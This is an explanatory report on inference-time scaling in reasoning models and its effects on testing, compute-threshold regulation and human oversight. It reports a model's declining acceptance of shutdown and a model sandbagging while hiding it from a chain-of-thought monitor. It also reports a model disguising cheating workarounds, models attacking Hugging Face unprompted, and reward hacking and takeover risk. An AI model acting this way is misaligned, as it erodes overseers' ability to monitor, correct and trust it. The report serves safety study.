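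Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked models for a particular amount, up to about 16,000 tokens, and they separately collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Sorting by length often showed steeper declines in accuracy. DeepSeek's R1, for example, fell from 70% to 30% on the counting task with five distractions. But a model may write more because it is confused, so sorting by length doesn't show that length caused the errors. The requested budgets are better evidence of cause, and their results were more mixed. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high.

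Gema and colleagues' most direct safety result came from multiple-choice questions about being shut down, such as how a model would feel about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned for longer. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it barely changed. Sonnet 4 often expressed doubt about whether its stated preference was real. It was the only model with a consistent decline on this task, and results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

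The experiment measured what models said and did not test whether they would resist a shutdown. Anthropic has replaced Sonnet 4 several times since, so we can't infer from the result how current models would answer. But the result shows that a model's answers to safety questions can depend on how long it reasons, so test results at one setting may not hold at another.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models had a more basic limit. They tested models including o3-mini, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves,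 so 7 disks take 127 moves and 10 take 1,023.

Models without long reasoning matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on inference-time scaling.

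Lawsen (2025) replied to the Apple team within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Its strongest objection concerns the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable versions.

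Lawsen argued that models failed on the Tower of Hanoi because they chose to stop writing out long lists of moves, and cited outputs that broke off "to avoid making this too long". The token limit alone can't explain the failures. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but most models failed before 9 disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models usually got it right. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have remembered the solution.

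The Apple study is still reasonable evidence that models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures without tools. It no longer supports the claim that AI reasoning has a general limit, given the research mathematics that AI produced in 2026.

### Why newer models may keep improving

If early reasoning models levelled off and newer ones keep gaining at tens of millions of tokens, something probably changed in how developers train or run them. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) offers an explanation based on how much compute models use per task in training. A model that never writes more than 100,000 tokens on a training problem may learn to use that many well and gain nothing from a million. Or it may learn habits, such as checking its work and trying another approach, that still help when it writes more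 than it ever did in training. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

The definition needs a boundary between practised and unpractised amounts of compute. Tillman sets it at N, chosen so that tasks using no more than N compute each account for 99% of all training compute. The maximum used on any training task would be misleading, because one unusually long task could raise it without teaching the model much. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond N.

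- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising.
- The slope is how fast the score rises beyond N compared with the earlier trend. If f is the curve fitted to budgets below N, the slope at a larger budget C is the number p for which score(C) = f(N) + p·[f(C) − f(N)].

Suppose a model scores 50% at N and had been gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The old trend predicts 60% at 10N. If the model scores 55%, the slope is 0.5. If its score stops rising at 20N, the ceiling is 20. Tillman expects higher ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cyber security, where a model can recognise partial progress.

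Tillman counts o1 and R1 among the models that could not extrapolate. Research on early models with known training limits supports this. *e3* (2025), from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, found that most existing reasoning models did not extrapolate well beyond the lengths used in training. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a way past this limit, in which the model repeatedly reasons and summarises instead of writing one unbroken chain of thought. Models using this method kept improving at ten times the length used in training. Compaction in AISI's tests may help for a similar reason: although the whole run is very long, the model works on a manageable stretch of text at any one time.

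Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, found a related difference among eight open models. On hard problems, R1 was right 61% of the time when its reasoning was short and 48% when it was long. The newer Qwen3-32B did better with long reasoning, at 45% compared with 22% for short. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning algorithm, since DeepSeek trained R1 with one that has a known bias related to length. Their explanation partly supports Tillman's but is also an alternative to it. The comparison covers lengths that the models produced on their own, so it doesn't test what happens beyond N.

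Outsiders can verify only part of Tillman's account for the leading commercial models. They can measure whether a score is still rising at 50 million tokens, as AISI did, but they don't know N, the compute a model uses per task in training, because developers don't publish it. A curve that rises to 50 million tokens could mean that a model trained on much shorter tasks is extrapolating, or that its developer trained it on tasks of that length. Tillman believes that developers began to master extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. The timing fits AISI's finding that cyber models began to use much larger budgets well around November 2025, but longer training tasks would produce the same pattern.

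The two explanations imply different results at budgets nobody has tried. Gains should fade somewhere beyond the training range if developers have simply trained on longer tasks, but could continue well past it if the models extrapolate. An outside tester who sees a rising curve can't currently tell which to expect.

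## What follows for testing, regulation and human control

### Tests with small budgets

Safety testers have to choose a budget even when they can't predict where a capability curve will stop rising. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026), in the lecture *RL for LLMs*, argues that their budgets are far below what a serious attacker could afford. Tests for dangerous capabilities typically cost less than $100, while a government could easily spend $10 million on inference. Even AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than $60 each.

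Brown proposes measuring a model's score at several budgets and projecting the trend to larger ones. Suppose a model completes 10% of a set of hacking tasks at $1 each, 20% at $10 and 30% at $100. If every tenfold increase keeps adding 10 points, it would complete 80% at $10 million. The projection is more useful than the 30% alone, but it assumes that a trend seen over two tenfold increases will continue for five more, and the gains could stop before then. Some abilities, such as completing AISI's 20-hour exercise, may not show up at all on small budgets, so testers would have no trend to project.

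How much an attacker gains from spending more also depends on the task. An attacker who pays for thousands of attempts has to recognise the one that worked. This is easy when breaking into a computer system but much harder when developing a biological weapon, because checking takes laboratory work. Brown's comparison is therefore probably most worrying for cyber security.

Projection works less well for agents that run for a long time. Brown notes that o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes, while current systems of agents can work for days or weeks. If an agent could work for months, the only sure way to learn what it can do after a month would be to run it for a month, and developers may have a newer model by then. An agent's behaviour, such as whether it stays within its instructions, may also change abruptly even if its score rises smoothly.

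In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster, Caparelli Piochi suggests a more modest rule that would require developers to declare the largest reasoning budget they offer and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. A company that runs the model on its own servers could comply, but nobody can set such a limit for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run for as long as they can pay.

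Letting a model reason for longer during tests gives a better picture of what it can do, but it can also make the model more likely to suspect a test, and good behaviour is then weaker evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 51% at the highest.

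Developers can also add safeguards before they know whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This approach suits reasoning models because a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. But safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes safeguards against cyberattacks, acknowledges that extra checks can slow or stop defensive security work.

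### Thresholds based on training compute

Several laws use training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's AI safety law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a now-revoked US executive order.

Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that inference-time scaling could break this approach. He revised the argument in October 2025 in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Ord considers one case in which developers and users spend the extra inference on answering questions, and another in which developers spend it on training the next model.

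In the first case, a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. Ord's rule of thumb is

effective training compute = training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP, well above both legal thresholds. Regulators can't easily fix this by counting inference compute too, because they can classify a model once by its training, but the amount of inference changes with every use.

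DeepSeek's R1 shows that a model below the EU's training compute threshold can come close to the best of its time. Caparelli Piochi puts its training at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, and notes that it matched o1's reported performance. We can't tell from R1 how much of that performance came from inference, because DeepSeek also trained its models unusually efficiently.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested Ord's first case against public benchmark results. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. For models from every period, scores rose with more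 tokens but eventually flattened. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

One comparison shows how much training compute inference can replace. To score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens in total, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. With the corrected figure, a tenfold increase in inference replaces about a sevenfold increase in training compute, rather than the roughly fivefold increase implied by 1.4.

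Raising a 10²⁴ model to the level of a 10²⁷ model would take about 3,000 times as much inference if the corrected rate held that far. Ruiloba Portilla's data don't support extending the rate that far, but they don't establish a firm limit either. Scores on GPQA Diamond have to flatten as they approach 100%. The groups also contain different models, so the curves don't show what happens when one model gets a larger budget, and the analysis leaves out repeated attempts. AISI's curves for single models on cyber tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt.

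The cleanest comparison is between two open models OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from longer reasoning as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder tests. If that pattern holds for dangerous tasks, small models will have the most trouble catching up on the tasks that most concern regulators.

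Training compute therefore remains a useful first filter, though a model below the threshold may still be dangerous. Ord's February essay has a heading about "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but he softened this in the October report, writing only that inference scaling would "complicate" it. He suggests a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or rules based on capability tests with large inference budgets. The EU AI Act already allows regulators to classify a model by its capabilities, and the accompanying code of practice tells developers to account for inference compute, but California's law would need amending.

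Regulating inference directly would be harder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run models, such as identity checks on customers who rent computing power. Companies already sell or use the basic technology for fifteen of them. But Ansari judges none of the twenty adequate against a government that runs the model itself, the kind of attacker in Brown's $10 million example.

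### Models that train their successors

Ord's second case starts from AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure used the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the program much stronger but slower. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the next search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the full system had a rating of 5,185, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

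A developer could try the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, training a new model to give the resulting answers with less reasoning, and repeating the process. Ord notes that this might stall quickly, because most questions can't be settled as clearly as a game of Go, and that as of October 2025 no company was known to have made it work for language models.

The compute in this loop counts as training, so the final model would probably exceed the EU threshold. But Ord reads the EU's obligations as beginning only when a company puts the model on the European market, which would let a developer repeat the cycle many times before any regulator had to examine the model. Ansari cites a legal analysis under which the Act also covers most internal use, but adds that nobody has worked out how to apply it to such use.

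Ruiloba Portilla finds this case harder to dismiss than the first, though the evidence is indirect. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data than is optimal under the standard formula for efficient training, which makes the models cheaper to run. Falling prices also make it easier to generate large amounts of reasoning for the next model to learn from. Both trends would help a developer run such a loop, but they would also occur if companies only wanted to serve customers more cheaply.

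For now, oversight before release depends largely on the companies. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without being instructed to. It also restricted Astra internally before release. OpenAI set these rules itself and decided when it had met them.

### How much warning high costs would give

An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people can't take back, would be harder if the first capable systems were very expensive to run. A developer normally finishes training a model with enough chips to run a huge number of copies of it. Ord points out in his original essay that if each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many. The first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people, so researchers could study them and governments could see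 demonstrations before companies used them widely.

High costs would also limit how many groups could run a dangerous model at full strength, according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025. A country that stole one would still need the chips and electricity to run it. But these limits matter mainly for large-scale use. As Ord acknowledges, someone who wants help with a single weapon needs only a few very expensive answers.

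The warning also doesn't last long, because prices fall quickly. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold drop. He sees this as a reason to pay for expensive runs now and use the time to prepare. Most estimates have prices falling more slowly. If the price falls by a factor of r each year, the same drop takes log(10,000) / log(r) years.

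| Yearly fall in price | Basis | Time from $1 million to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | Epoch AI, slowest benchmark | 4.2 years |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, median | 2.4 years |
| 73-fold | Ruiloba Portilla, median | 2.1 years |
| 900-fold | Epoch AI, fastest benchmark | 1.4 years |
| 10,000-fold | Brown's illustration | 1 year |

About two years is a reasonable central guess, but the uncertainty is wide. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of how fast prices fall ranges from 27-fold to 32,000-fold a year, depending on how much weight is given to o1, an early and very expensive model. These trends also come from ordinary benchmarks, and prices for dangerous abilities might fall at a different rate.

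Training a model on its own outputs that took a lot of inference compute could further shorten the wait for a capability to become affordable. AlphaGo Zero's network could play at professional strength without search because it had learned from the results of search. If language models can do the same, a developer wouldn't have to wait for cheaper chips.

Most importantly, testers can warn about an ability in advance only if someone pays for the expensive run first. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the cost of thorough testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year. If testers spend only $100, they may not discover an ability until everyone else can afford to use it.

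### Reading the chain of thought

Reasoning models gave safety researchers one clear benefit, a written record of intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, explains that this record can be revealing because developers reward only the final answer, so a model has no direct incentive to hide an intention to misbehave from its written reasoning. A second AI system can read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than watching only actions and final answers. Later tests found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

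A chain of thought can still leave out what drove an answer. In one test, OpenAI added an opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in Astra's chain of thought looked independent of that opinion.

By September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and left them empty more often. It could also do more without a chain of thought. AISI measured its time horizon on mathematics with no written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

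Astra also had much more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' lack of such control as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI asked models to follow rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16% and GPT-5.5 2%. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught few of the deliberate errors, although it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

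When OpenAI gave Astra a secret mathematics problem that it could solve only by reasoning at length, a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions always noticed. Monitoring therefore still seems to work for plans that need long written reasoning, but this protection will weaken if models keep getting better at working without written reasoning.

### Recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) added a concern about the model's looping architecture, also known as recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) explains the method in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*. An ordinary model passes each token once through a stack of layers, then writes the next token. A looped model sends the token through some of the layers several times before writing the next one. The intermediate results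 are numbers that people can't read.

Suppose a looped model has 100 layers and passes through 40 of them three times. It performs 60 + 3 × 40 = 180 layers of computation per token, with the weights of only 100 layers. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which makes them commercially attractive when inference is expensive.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique. The depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to a post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues that looping doesn't by itself hide the chain of thought. Looping may let a model write fewer reasoning tokens, but so does making the model larger.

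Several critics were less worried about Astra than about the precedent it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Kahn reports that Kokotajlo called for an industry standard with precise technical limits. A limit on depth alone would be incomplete, because Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, even though its depth is apparently close to GPT-4's.

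OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it is still looking for the cause. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), published days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" for other reasons. Pachocki says models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down because of better pre-training. If Pachocki is right, banning recurrent depth would remove only one of several threats to monitoring.

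### Rewards for passing the check

Losing the ability to see a model's reasoning matters more if training teaches the model to cheat. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the automatic check accepts. In the earlier example, four of the 16 answers passed the check. If two of those four had passed by exploiting a flaw in it, they would have earned the same advantage as the other two, and training would have made the exploit more likely.

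Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, that models are learning to game the grading, and that this could lead to catastrophe.

Pachocki describes a related danger. A model may start with well-intentioned reasoning, but enough training on very hard goals can teach it to distort that reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. OpenAI saw possible signs of this in programming tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to say openly that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI says Astra's descriptions aren't necessarily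 deliberate concealment.

By contrast, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is evidence of real improvement, but Astra is also harder to monitor and often identifies tasks as possible tests, so the fall in detected misbehaviour may overstate the improvement. None of these experiments measures the chance of a takeover. They provide much stronger support for Christiano's account of what training can reward than for the three-year forecast, which also depends on how capable AI systems become and whether people could still stop them.
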